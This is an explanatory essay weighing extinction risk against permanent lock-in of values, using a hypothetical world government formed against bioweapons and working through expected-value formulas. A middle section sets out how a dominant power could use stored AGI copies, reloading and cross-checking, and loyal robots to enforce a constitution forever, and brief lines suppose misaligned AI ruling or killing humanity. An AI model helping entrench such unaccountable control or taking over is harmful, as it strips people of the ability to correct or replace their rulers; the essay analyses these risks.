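Bostrom also raised the possibility of one country using a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan thinks modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for this. By contrast, the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, thinks even a small lead could soon become decisive in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Caplan and MacAskill disagree about whether rivals could copy the technology faster than the leader could exploit it.

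Caplan addresses the tradeoff between extinction risk and lock-in, warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government that later turns totalitarian. He accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. He gives the example that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while countries that waged "total war" on it often starved. This is weak evidence about extinction, because a country that neglects poverty can see the results and change course, but nobody would be left to learn from ignoring a pathogen that caused extinction.

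His stronger point is that totalitarian governments are bad at noticing danger. People keep quiet about looming disasters because reporting them can look disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such governments can deal very effectively with threats they take seriously, as Stalin did when he built nuclear weapons very quickly. A world government that became totalitarian might therefore police known pathogens well but fail to prevent a kind of catastrophe its leaders had not thought of, and so lose part of the safety that justified creating it.

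### Whether surveillance makes regimes last

Caplan agrees that surveillance would make dissent easier to root out, but he doubts that it would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because they were already extremely stable while their leaders remained committed. After Stalin, the Soviet government could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. Even complete surveillance of an ambitious official would not reveal what he will do once he is in charge.

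Recent evidence suggests that surveillance reduces protest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. In weather that usually makes protest more likely, places that had bought more of the technology had less unrest. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software, including products for commercial customers, so repression and innovation may reinforce each other.

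Governments buy cameras where they already expect trouble, and using the weather helps correct for this. It does not remove every difference between the places, since a government that buys more cameras may also hire more police. More importantly, all the places in the study were in one country, whose national government survived throughout, so the study can show that the technology suppressed protest but not that it made the regime last longer.

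By the 1980s, about 1% of East Germany's population were informers for the Stasi, its secret police. The Stasi recruited informers more intensively in some districts than in others, so *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. After reunification, people in counties that had had more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and were more exposed to unemployment.

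The distrust and poverty caused by surveillance therefore outlasted the state that carried it out, but communist values did not. The state collapsed in 1989 despite its informers, when Gorbachev's reforms were spreading through the Soviet bloc. This fits Caplan's view that change at the top mattered more than gaps in the surveillance of ordinary citizens.

Neither study provides much evidence about permanence. For a regime to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its average chance of collapse each year must be less than one in a million. Decades of data on human governments are not enough to distinguish that from one in a thousand. The case for permanence therefore has to rest on technologies that would change how governments work.

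### How an AI system could enforce a constitution

Human officials die, change their minds and pursue ambitions of their own. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a government could use AGI to replace them with officials that have none of these weaknesses. MacAskill summarises their argument with a single dominant power that wants to enforce some constitution forever. The constitution could be long and complicated. The power could proceed as follows:

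1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI could run the country itself, or all military and police robots could obey the constitution, consult the AGI in unclear cases and stop anyone from building disloyal robots.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
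4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check the AI systems then in charge, which will have learned and changed since their training.

MacAskill compares consulting a stored mind to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Written laws leave gaps that later judges fill with their own opinions. A stored mind could answer questions about situations its makers never imagined.

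The procedure requires solving the alignment problem, which means giving an AGI the intended goal. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. The government would need AI only about as intelligent as humans. It could ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. And it might accept an AGI that shared its values only approximately, because the alternative is to hand power to many generations of humans whose values will drift further. They add that if alignment proves impossible, misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world instead of humans.

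Keeping the stored goal intact is much easier. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of damage, and the government keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of an error is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, which is why Finnveden and colleagues think digital minds could last for millions or even billions of years without random corruption. Storing the copies on different continents would prevent one meteor from ruining them all.

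Majority voting corrects only errors that arise independently in different copies. If the first AGI misunderstood the constitution, every copy would misunderstand it the same way, and reloading the original would restore the mistake. The procedure would therefore preserve whatever values the founders installed, including any they installed by accident.

Checking successors against the original is harder than storing it. An AGI that has been stored for a thousand years cannot judge a new dispute until someone explains what has happened in the meantime, and the explanation may influence its verdict. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking many copies, giving them the facts and arguments in different orders, and letting them debate. If the copies reach different conclusions because of the order alone, something has gone wrong. The government could also have a less informed copy question a better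 informed one, to see whether the latter has broken a rule it originally meant to keep.

If some disagreements remained, a government that feared change above all could choose a safe but mediocre option and keep its AI systems from encountering the arguments behind them again. It could even halt philosophy altogether. Even an incoherent set of values could then last, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. This is especially worrying if the original values were suboptimal, since the system would treat a good moral argument against them as a fault to correct.

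The government would also have to defeat human opponents. Coups usually depend on soldiers or police who join the plotters or stand aside, and robots that share the government's goals would do neither. Finnveden and colleagues think the government could watch every person with an AI system as attentive as a human guard. They estimate that renting the computing power for one such guard cost about US$10 an hour in 2022. That comes to about US$88,000 per person per year, or US$700 trillion for everyone, which is several times world GDP. The price would have to fall about 600-fold to reach the US$140 per person that Bostrom considered affordable for his wearable monitors. Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. At those rates, the fall would take 11 to 36 years, though current chips are approaching physical limits.

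They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. A dominant government would mainly have to stop people from building weapons capable of worldwide destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to prevent worldwide destruction anyway, so they do not count the resources this takes as part of what lock-in requires. This is one of the closest links between the two risks, because a government that has built a system to protect humanity from extinction already has much of what it needs to make its own rule permanent.

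Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if no alien civilisation intervenes, but they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI system's values might drift.

### Long lives, designed subjects and fixed minds

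Rulers who never died would not need successors. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish. Each copy would care about its own happiness and might fight the others. A government made up of these copies could be less stable than one made up of AI systems that cared only about the constitution.

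Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways before they die of old age. This seems to count against Caplan's emphasis on succession, but the average does not measure how long a ruler already safe from coups, revolts and invasion would last. For someone in Stalin's position, death was the main remaining obstacle to staying in power, so removing it could add far more than four years.

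Even rulers who die could control what their successors want. Caplan imagines a party that uses brain scans or genetic tests to exclude sceptics, or a state that breeds obedient citizens and raises them in orphanages. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so he thinks a dictator could eventually do without surveillance. Such a regime could have no police or prisons, and outside observers might find no unhappy citizens.

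This applies only once every potential rebel is a designed being and the design is completely reliable. Until then, the government would have to control the people born before the change. Even temporary surveillance could help make values permanent, because it could keep a regime in power until the regime no longer needed it.

Caplan thinks that if parents rather than governments make the choices, genetic engineering would leave the world as diverse as it is now, because parents want such different things for their children. He lowers his 5% estimate to 3% if cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality arrives and parents remain free to decide how to use it, and raises it to 10% if governments regulate it extensively. MacAskill, by contrast, worries that even without a dictator, people would give their children the moral views that prevail at the time. He cites the physicist Max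 Planck's remark that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work in the same way.

They could both be right about different traits. Parents who disagree about religion and careers would preserve those disagreements, but a moral mistake that nearly all parents share would pass to nearly all children. Most societies once accepted slavery, and parents choosing freely in such a society would have produced few abolitionists.

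People might also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill describes a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his faith, and a political extremist who makes her loyalty to a party irrevocable to prove how deep it is. Social pressure might push ordinary people to do the same with views that their community considers essential. Less drastic changes could have a similar effect if they also make people unwilling to reverse them, as when someone chooses to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey him. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that rulers who expected a moral argument to change their minds could commit their resources to their original purpose in advance, or arrange never to hear the argument.

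### How ten years of power could become permanent

Nobody has these technologies yet, but MacAskill argues that a new world government would not need them at the start. If its leaders could very probably stay in power for 10 years, they could use that time to develop the means to stay for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government might start by securing only its own position and choose later which laws to make permanent.

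If each period is twice as long as the one before, the leaders are far more likely to rule for a very long time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose they have a 90% chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts 10 years, their chance of ruling for a thousand years is about 0.003%. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one doubles in length, they have a 48% chance of surviving seven periods, which add up to more than a thousand years. They have a 17% chance of surviving seventeen periods, or more than a million years.

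MacAskill's argument depends on each period giving the leaders enough new control to make the next one twice as long. Past rulers also used their power to entrench themselves, but they aged and relied on human supporters, and their hold on power did not keep doubling. The argument therefore still requires AI, but it shows that a dictatorship could become permanent even if it began before the necessary AI existed, provided it survived until the AI arrived.

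Leaders would have non-ideological motives to begin this process. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could compress decades of political and technological upheaval into a single year, so people in power might need unusual stability just to live out their natural lives in safety. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checking of AI systems, extending the arrangement might take few extra resources. MacAskill adds that leaders who expected to live indefinitely would benefit personally from keeping power. He also notes that some of the infrastructure for securing power, such as widespread surveillance, would reduce the danger from new technologies like easily available bioweapons. Leaders could therefore build it for safety and later use it to keep power.

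Lock-in does not always require a single power. If groups can easily defend the territory they hold, conquest stops and the first division of territory may last. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where great distances might make star systems very hard to attack, so whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. A reader of MacAskill's summary of his essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, objected that many immortal institutions with conflicting values would compete, and natural selection would keep changing which values survived. This is a good objection if some territory is worth attacking or some values help a group grow, but it has less force if defence always wins and AI systems are equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals, which Finnveden and colleagues consider plausible.

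### How likely lock-in is

MacAskill and Guive Assadi think it reasonably likely that the coming century will see lock-in or other effects that last about as long as civilisation does. According to Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their work, this is "at least as likely as extinction". That comparison covers good lock-in as well as bad, and lasting influences too weak to count as lock-in, so it does not mean that a permanent bad regime is as likely as extinction.

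MacAskill also estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, will fall by about a third this century. This could mean a one in three chance that events this century settle how good the future will be, and a two in three chance that they settle nothing. It could also mean near certainty that they settle some important features and leave others open. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, so they must account for more than a sixth of the original variance.

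Both estimates are personal judgements, and they depend heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives. In 2025 MacAskill cited forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus of a 77% chance that AGI would arrive by 2045 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2100. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years at over one in three. Permanent enforcement by AI would also require that someone solve alignment, gain enough power and want to use it to make their values permanent. If AGI had a 90% chance of arriving and each of these three steps had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the probability of this route would be about 31%. If each step had a 40% chance instead, it would be about 6%. MacAskill's other routes, such as the division of space, would add to either figure.

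It is especially uncertain how many people would want to fix their values forever. MacAskill points to many attempts to eliminate rival beliefs. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. MacAskill adds that almost anyone with strong values has a reason to protect them, since liberals and fascists would each want to avoid the risk of a future shaped by the other's values. But trying to destroy a rival belief is different from giving up the power to change one's own. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost no one might choose to build an institution they could not later change, and that most people might reach fairly similar values after enough reflection.

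They also give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If society has a constant chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. With a chance of one in ten thousand per year, this would probably happen within 7,000 years, a short time compared with the millions of years that life on Earth could last. But the chance within this century would be only 1%, so the argument supports eventual lock-in much better than it supports lock-in soon.

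Some people doubt that anyone alive today can predictably affect such distant events. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* treats this doubt as a clear reason for longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, to concentrate on extinction. MacAskill replies that past instability is poor evidence of future instability, because a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

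For governments deciding whether to form a world government, the overall probability of lock-in matters less than how much their decision would change it. MacAskill does not estimate that change separately. Caplan comes closer, with an estimate that rises from 5% overall to 25% if only one country remains. But his estimate covers a thousand years and any world government, including one that arose through conquest. The risk might be much lower under a government with strong safeguards.

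## Weighing survival against a worse future: a worked case

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi put numbers on the bioweapons case, which they call Strong World Government. The new government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but it would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. MacAskill and Assadi think the governments should refuse this. Under Maxipok, they should accept it, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

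### Existential and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare every action with a baseline in which the decision-makers simply waste the time or money under their control. Here, the baseline is to leave the world as it is. The gain in expected value from an action x over the baseline b is:

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- Px is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe if the governments take action x.
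- Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if the governments take action x and no existential catastrophe occurs.
- Kb is the same expected value under the baseline.

The formula assigns an existential catastrophe a value of zero. Its first part is the existential impact, which is the increase in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value the future would have had without the action. Its second part is the trajectory impact, which is the change in the future's value multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe and has that future.

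MacAskill and Assadi state the two percentages but do not work out the result or try other numbers, so the calculations below are not theirs.

Let an unspoiled future be worth 1, and suppose that bioterrorism is the only existential risk. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, so forming the government lowers the expected value of the future by 4% of the value of an unspoiled one. A direct comparison gives the same answer, since the expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it.

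The division between the two halves is partly a convention. The futures that the government rescues are also futures under the government, so they are worth 0.95 rather than 1. The formula counts them at full value in the first half and subtracts the difference in the second. If it subtracted the difference in the first half instead, the halves would be +0.0095 and −0.0495. The total would still be −0.04, and only the total matters for the decision.

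Other existential risks do not change the conclusion if the government has no effect on them. If humanity had a 10% chance of succumbing to something else, the gain from survival and the loss from a worse future would both shrink by a tenth, and the total would be −0.036. But a world government might also prevent wars between major powers. If it cut these other risks from 10% to 5% as well as ending bioterrorism, the future would be worth about 0.90 with the government and 0.89 without it, so the government would be slightly better.

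### The break-even rule

When a measure removes a risk completely, the formula becomes simpler. If the risk is r and the measure is expected to destroy a share d of the future's value, the future is worth 1 − d with the measure and 1 − r without it. The measure is therefore worth taking only if r is greater than d. In the original case, r is 1% and d is 5%, so it is not worth taking.

If some risk remains, the rule needs a small correction because the loss affects only the futures in which humanity survives. The measure is then worth taking if d is less than (Px − Pb)/Px. For example, a government that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would be worth forming if it destroyed less than about 11% of the future's value.

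Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the verdict can reverse.

| Assumption changed | Value without the government | Value with the government | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original case) | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| The risk is 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| The 5% loss has only a 10% chance of happening | 0.99 | 0.995 | +0.005 |
| The government only halves the 1% risk | 0.99 | 0.945 | −0.045 |

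Forming the government is clearly worthwhile if it removes a 20% extinction risk. It might be worthwhile even against a 1% risk if strong safeguards make the loss of value unlikely and the founders have good reason to trust those safeguards. A 10% chance of losing 5% of the future's value is an expected loss of 0.5%, half the 1% expected loss from extinction. The expected losses are equal when the chance of losing that 5% is 20%.

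But the expected loss also depends on how bad the worst regimes would be. Caplan guessed that a single world government would bring a 25% chance of totalitarianism lasting a thousand years or more. Suppose such a regime never ended and destroyed everything of value, and the government did no harm otherwise. The expected loss would then be 25% of the future's value, so the government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk larger than 25%.

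Maxipok would give the right answer here. A regime that destroys everything of value is an existential catastrophe, so it lowers Px from 1 to 0.75 and leaves Kx unchanged. The existential impact of forming the government to stop a 1% risk is then −0.24, so under Maxipok the government should not be formed.

### How long the danger and the regime last

Much of the result in the original case comes from the danger lasting a century while the loss lasts forever. The terrorists might instead pose a 1% risk in every century, which the government would remove for good. Without the government, humanity's chance of surviving five centuries would be 0.99^5, or about 95.1%, and its chance of surviving six would be about 94.1%. The government keeps 95% of the value in every century, so from the sixth century on, each century is worth more in expectation with the government than without it.

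The government needs longer to make up for its early losses. If every century counts equally, its running total overtakes the baseline in the tenth century. The gap then keeps growing, because the expected value without the government never totals more than 99 centuries' worth. If civilisation could otherwise last a million years, the government would secure 9,500 centuries' worth. It would be the better choice even if it destroyed 98% of the value of every century.

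This result is much too strong to rely on, because it assumes that nobody will ever find a milder defence, that the government will work perfectly for a million years, and that nothing else could end civilisation. It does show that a permanent danger can justify a permanent defence that requires great sacrifices. If vaccines and air filters would make the weapons harmless within a century, the original numbers are closer to the truth.

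Permanent protection is also worth far more than protection that lasts a century. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that preventing existential catastrophe may not be astronomically valuable, for reasons explained in *Summary*, a forum post on his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. If the risk is high in every century, surviving this one gains less than one might think because the future is probably short, and if the risk is low, there is little of it to remove.

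The bioweapons case fits this argument well. Suppose the 1% risk recurs in every century, but the government removes it only in this one. This raises the expected value of the future from 99 centuries' worth to 100. If the government also makes every century 5% worse, the total falls to 95.

A regime that ended when the danger passed would sacrifice much less value. Losing 5% of the value of one century reduces the value of a million-year future by only 0.0005%. Judged by total long-run value, the governments should readily accept a harsh regime for a hundred years if they could be sure that it would then give up power. But MacAskill's argument about lock-in escape velocity suggests that a hundred years might be ample time for its leaders to make their rule permanent.

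### If another civilisation would take our place

The formula assigns human extinction a value of zero, which leaves out Forethought's point that another species or aliens might take our place. Forethought's estimates imply about a 25% chance (half of a half) that our region stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, human extinction destroys only 25% of the future's value on average, which gives the 75% discount on the value of preventing it.

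The existential impact of the world government then falls from +0.01 to +0.0025. The trajectory impact stays at −0.05, because a surviving human civilisation would go on occupying the region and nobody would replace it merely for being 5% worse. The total falls from −0.04 to −0.0475. This makes little difference here because the government already did more harm than good, but it matters more in the variations. To justify a 5% loss, the government would now have to remove a risk of more than 20%, instead of more than 5%. Removing a 20% risk, which previously made the government clearly worthwhile, would now produce a gain exactly equal to the loss.

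MacAskill estimates that alien civilisations have about an even chance of settling our region, citing research on how such civilisations spread. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and colleagues, tries to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. It proposes that "grabby" civilisations, which expand and take control of the space around them, will soon fill the universe. Civilisations like ours therefore have to appear early, before others take the places where they would have evolved. Hanson and colleagues add that grabby civilisations must expand very fast, because we would already see slower ones as large regions in our sky.

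If the model is correct, aliens would probably reach our part of space eventually. But nobody has observed a grabby civilisation, and the model relies heavily on a single fact, the date humans appeared. It also assumes that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby, so that our date is representative of when such civilisations begin.

The chance that another species replaces us on Earth depends on how we go extinct. A pathogen that killed only humans would leave other mammals to evolve, so the bioweapons case is favourable to the argument. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which contains MacAskill's essay, warns that the most likely causes of human extinction would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If another species had only a 10% chance of rebuilding civilisation and the estimate for aliens stayed the same, the discount would fall from 75% to 55%. An AI that killed humanity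 would probably build its own civilisation and keep aliens out.

MacAskill suggests that someone sceptical about long-term prediction might assume equal value. The forum post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects arguments on both sides. Humans are unusually compassionate among animals on Earth, so they may also be more compassionate than other intelligent species. If morality has no objective basis, a human civilisation is also more likely to produce what humans value. But different civilisations might converge on similar goals, and a human civilisation might cause more suffering than others. According to the post, little progress has been made, and none of these arguments yields a number.

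Preventing extinction can even do long-run harm if whoever replaced us would be better than us. With a 75% chance of replacement, preventing extinction does no long-run good if the replacements would on average be a third better than us, and does harm if they would be better still. If they would be half as good, the discount on the value of preventing extinction is 37.5%. People who expect humans to govern the future unusually well should therefore apply a smaller discount, but they should also expect a greater loss if a human government makes the future worse.

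### What people now alive have at stake

Extinction would kill people now alive, usually long before they would otherwise die, and the replacement argument does not make that any better for them. The long-run formula does not count their deaths separately from the loss of the future, and their lives would be a tiny part of a total that covers millions of years.

US government agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at roughly $10 million per death prevented, which allows a rough estimate of living people's stake. If the 1% risk is spread evenly over the century and the average person alive today has 40 years left, that person has about a 0.4% chance of being killed by the weapons. Across eight billion people, that is 32 million expected deaths, or $320 trillion, which is several times world GDP. This total is too high because people in poorer countries would pay much less money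 for the same reduction in risk, but even a tenth of it would justify very large spending on defence.

This is a strong reason to do something about the weapons, but it favours a world government only if that government would not make the same people's lives much worse. An average person with 40 years left would lose about a month of life in expectation to bioterrorism, because most people would survive the century's danger and any attack might come late in life. If the government made every year 5% worse, they would lose the equivalent of two years. By this measure, even people who cared only about themselves should reject the government.

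Living people would be better off under the government if most of its harm fell on later generations. This could happen if ordinary life remained pleasant but the loss of diversity slowly prevented moral progress. The average living person would gain overall if the government made their remaining years less than about 0.2% worse. People who dread a violent death, or who care deeply about their children's survival, might accept a larger loss. Citizens and their governments could then reasonably choose protection that makes the long-run future worse. Someone who counts future people equally would have to tell living people to accept a higher risk of death for the sake of people who do not yet exist.

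Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, people who never exist because of extinction lose nothing. A world government would also change who meets and has children, so most people born under it would never have existed without it. It would not have made them worse off, provided that their lives were worth living. This view therefore removes much of the long-run loss from both sides of the comparison, and the choice depends mainly on the people already alive.

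### From one example to real decisions

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that reducing existential risk is always best. MacAskill and Assadi examine a more careful version of Maxipok, which says that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall also does nearly as much as possible to reduce existential risk. If the bioweapons case is one of those decisions and the governments have only the two options, this version fails, because refusing the world government is the best action overall but does nothing to reduce the risk.

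Cotton-Barratt thinks this sets too high a standard for a rule of thumb. He points out in a reply (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*) that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a heuristic, which nobody expects to be right every time. Before abandoning it, he would want proof that better actions exist and practical guidance for finding them. This is a fair request, because the formula gives the right answer when someone knows all four quantities, but governments are unlikely to know any of them. Maxipok requires only an estimate of existential risk, which is already very difficult to make. Another commenter on Forethought's summary adds that rival countries could more easily agree not to destroy the world than agree on which values to preserve.

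That second advantage disappears in the bioweapons case, where following Maxipok means creating a world government. Countries would have to agree on its powers, and their decision could lock in values for a very long time.

The 5% loss is an assumption, and nobody has shown that an actual world government would have the effects in the example. Its effect on the future's value could even be positive. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses the danger that competition will push the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, as it did with the rise of agriculture. He lists three conditions that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defenders. Suppose that uncontrolled competition had a 10% chance of destroying half the future's value, and that a world government would prevent it. This benefit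 would cancel the 5% loss from authoritarian control, so the lower extinction risk would make the government better on balance.

The fall from 1% to 0% is also optimistic, since no government could stop every attack. Real governments would also have more than two options. Better disease monitoring and control of dangerous materials might halve the 1% risk without locking in any values. This would raise the future's expected value by 0.005, while the world government would lower it by 0.04. Even if the risk were 20%, narrower measures that cut it to 4% would leave the future worth 0.96, slightly more than the 0.95 under the world government. The break-even rule therefore applies only to the risk that remains after narrower measures have been taken.

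Forethought emphasises that its argument does not make preventing extinction less valuable in absolute terms. In the example, removing the 1% risk is still worth 0.01, and a way to remove it without the regime would gain the full amount.

Cotton-Barratt also suspects that most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best futures leave civilisation with less than 10% of the value it could have had. If so, a government with an expected loss of 5% would more often have about a 1 in 18 chance of destroying 90% of the future's value than a certainty of destroying 5%. The governments should still refuse it, but Maxipok also implies that they should.

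## Whether surviving futures differ enough in value for the trade-off to matter

The 5% loss in the bioweapons case matters only if a future can be moderately worse than the best one and stay that way. If humanity's future will be either nearly worthless or about as good as possible, a world government can do lasting harm only by causing an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, already covers.

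### Why Bostrom proposed Maxipok

Under Maxipok, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom bases this on how many people could live in the future. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, that is at least 10^16 lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation, and far more if humanity settles space.

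In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues from the size of the future that utilitarians should care more about making technological development safe than about making it fast. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years.

These comparisons show that survival matters more than faster growth or ordinary good deeds, but they leave out other changes that would last just as long. The philosopher Nick Beckstead raises this objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He calls lasting shifts in how the future unfolds "trajectory changes", and gives the US Constitution as a smaller example, because its framers could easily have written a different document and it is now hard to amend. By Bostrom's arithmetic, making a future of 10^16 lives permanently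 one millionth better would be worth as much as 10 billion lives, a hundred times the value of the tiny reduction in risk.

It is unclear whether anyone knows how to make such a change, and Beckstead concedes that people usually cannot predict which events will have lasting effects.

In an email reply that Beckstead published with his essay, Bostrom points out that permanent lock-in of a "radically suboptimal state" already counts as an existential catastrophe. He agrees that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and that people need a more complicated calculation if futures vary continuously. But he adds that extinction is all or nothing, and mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track". He also accepts that global values and coordination might vary by degrees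 and affect the long-run outcome by degrees.

Beckstead argues that we would need to be highly confident that surviving futures would converge on similar value before concluding, from the size of the future alone, that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve the future.

### How Dichotomy would dissolve the conflict

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi state a precise version of Bostrom's two groups, which they call Dichotomy. It holds that the difference humanity's descendants make to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or one very high level. Dichotomy also requires this to be true whatever we do, so no action could make an intermediate value likely.

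If Dichotomy is true, a world government cannot make the future reliably 5% worse, and Maxipok gives the right answer. If the loss of diversity eventually stops mattering, the governments should accept the regime and remove the 1% extinction risk. Otherwise, the expected loss of 5% must come from a small chance of permanent ruin, which Maxipok already counts as existential risk.

When a decision changes the chance of survival by only a percentage point or two, Dichotomy helps only if nearly all good futures are within a point or two of each other in value. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. If the upper group covered that whole range, a 5% loss of value could occur within it and still outweigh the benefit of removing a 1% extinction risk.

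### Whether decent societies converge on the best one

Bostrom's remark about the optimal track suggests one reason to believe Dichotomy. Moral progress might have a threshold, much as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape. A society good enough to achieve 1% of the value open to it might keep improving until it achieved 90%, while a worse society might end up achieving almost none.

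To test whether surviving futures differ much in value, MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The future could be the best possible, the worst possible or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wants, and no rival could force a change. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded.

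A defender of convergence can reply that even a selfish ruler will eventually run out of useful things to buy. Such a ruler would have what economists call quasilinear preferences, written as U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral ends. Each extra dollar spent on oneself adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each extra dollar spent on moral ends adds about the same amount.

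Suppose a person values x dollars of spending on themselves at f(x) = ln(x) and y dollars of spending on moral ends at g(y) = y/10 million. An extra dollar of personal spending then adds 1/x, which is less than a dollar of moral spending adds once x exceeds $10 million. Someone with $10 million therefore spends it all on themselves, while someone with $10 billion spends 99.9% of it on moral ends. A person who cared only a tenth as much about morality would keep the first $100 million, but would still spend 99% of a $10 billion fortune on moral ends. In a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, even people who cared only slightly about doing good could spend most of their resources on it.

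But some selfish wants are never satisfied. People might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems for their own sake. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world would stop wanting more once they were, but if many people share that ambition, they will compete without limit.

More seriously, people can have strong moral motives and still be wrong about morality. The dictator might keep one comfortable palace and spend everything else on temples to a favourite god, in which case greater wealth would make the mistake larger.

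Convergence is more plausible among people who want to do whatever is right but are unsure what that is, because pooling their evidence and arguments may bring their opinions closer together. It would not sway someone who wants temples regardless of what is right, because evidence about morality has no bearing on that wish. Even people who sincerely seek the truth may agree on a mistaken view, or may start from such different moral assumptions that the same arguments leave them far apart.

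Societies might also become alike for reasons other than moral insight. For example, competition between cultures could push every civilisation towards the same arrangement, good or bad. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because future people will probably understand such pressures and be able to coordinate against them.

Convergence is least reassuring if a world government restricts moral diversity. Free societies might need centuries of argument to find the best values, and such a government could stop the argument after fifty years. It would then lock in whatever values people had reached by that time, so the loss could be almost any size.

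### Whether value has a low ceiling

Dichotomy could also be true because a nearly perfect future is easy to achieve. It is hard to imagine a future much better than the "common-sense utopia" that MacAskill and Assadi describe, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, and choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

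To support the intuition, they say that no future seems good enough to justify trading a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But refusing this gamble implies only that the utopia is at least a thousandth as valuable as the best future. To count the utopia as near-best, one would have to refuse even a 90% chance of the best future with a 10% chance of extinction. Many people might refuse that too, though partly because they think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives.

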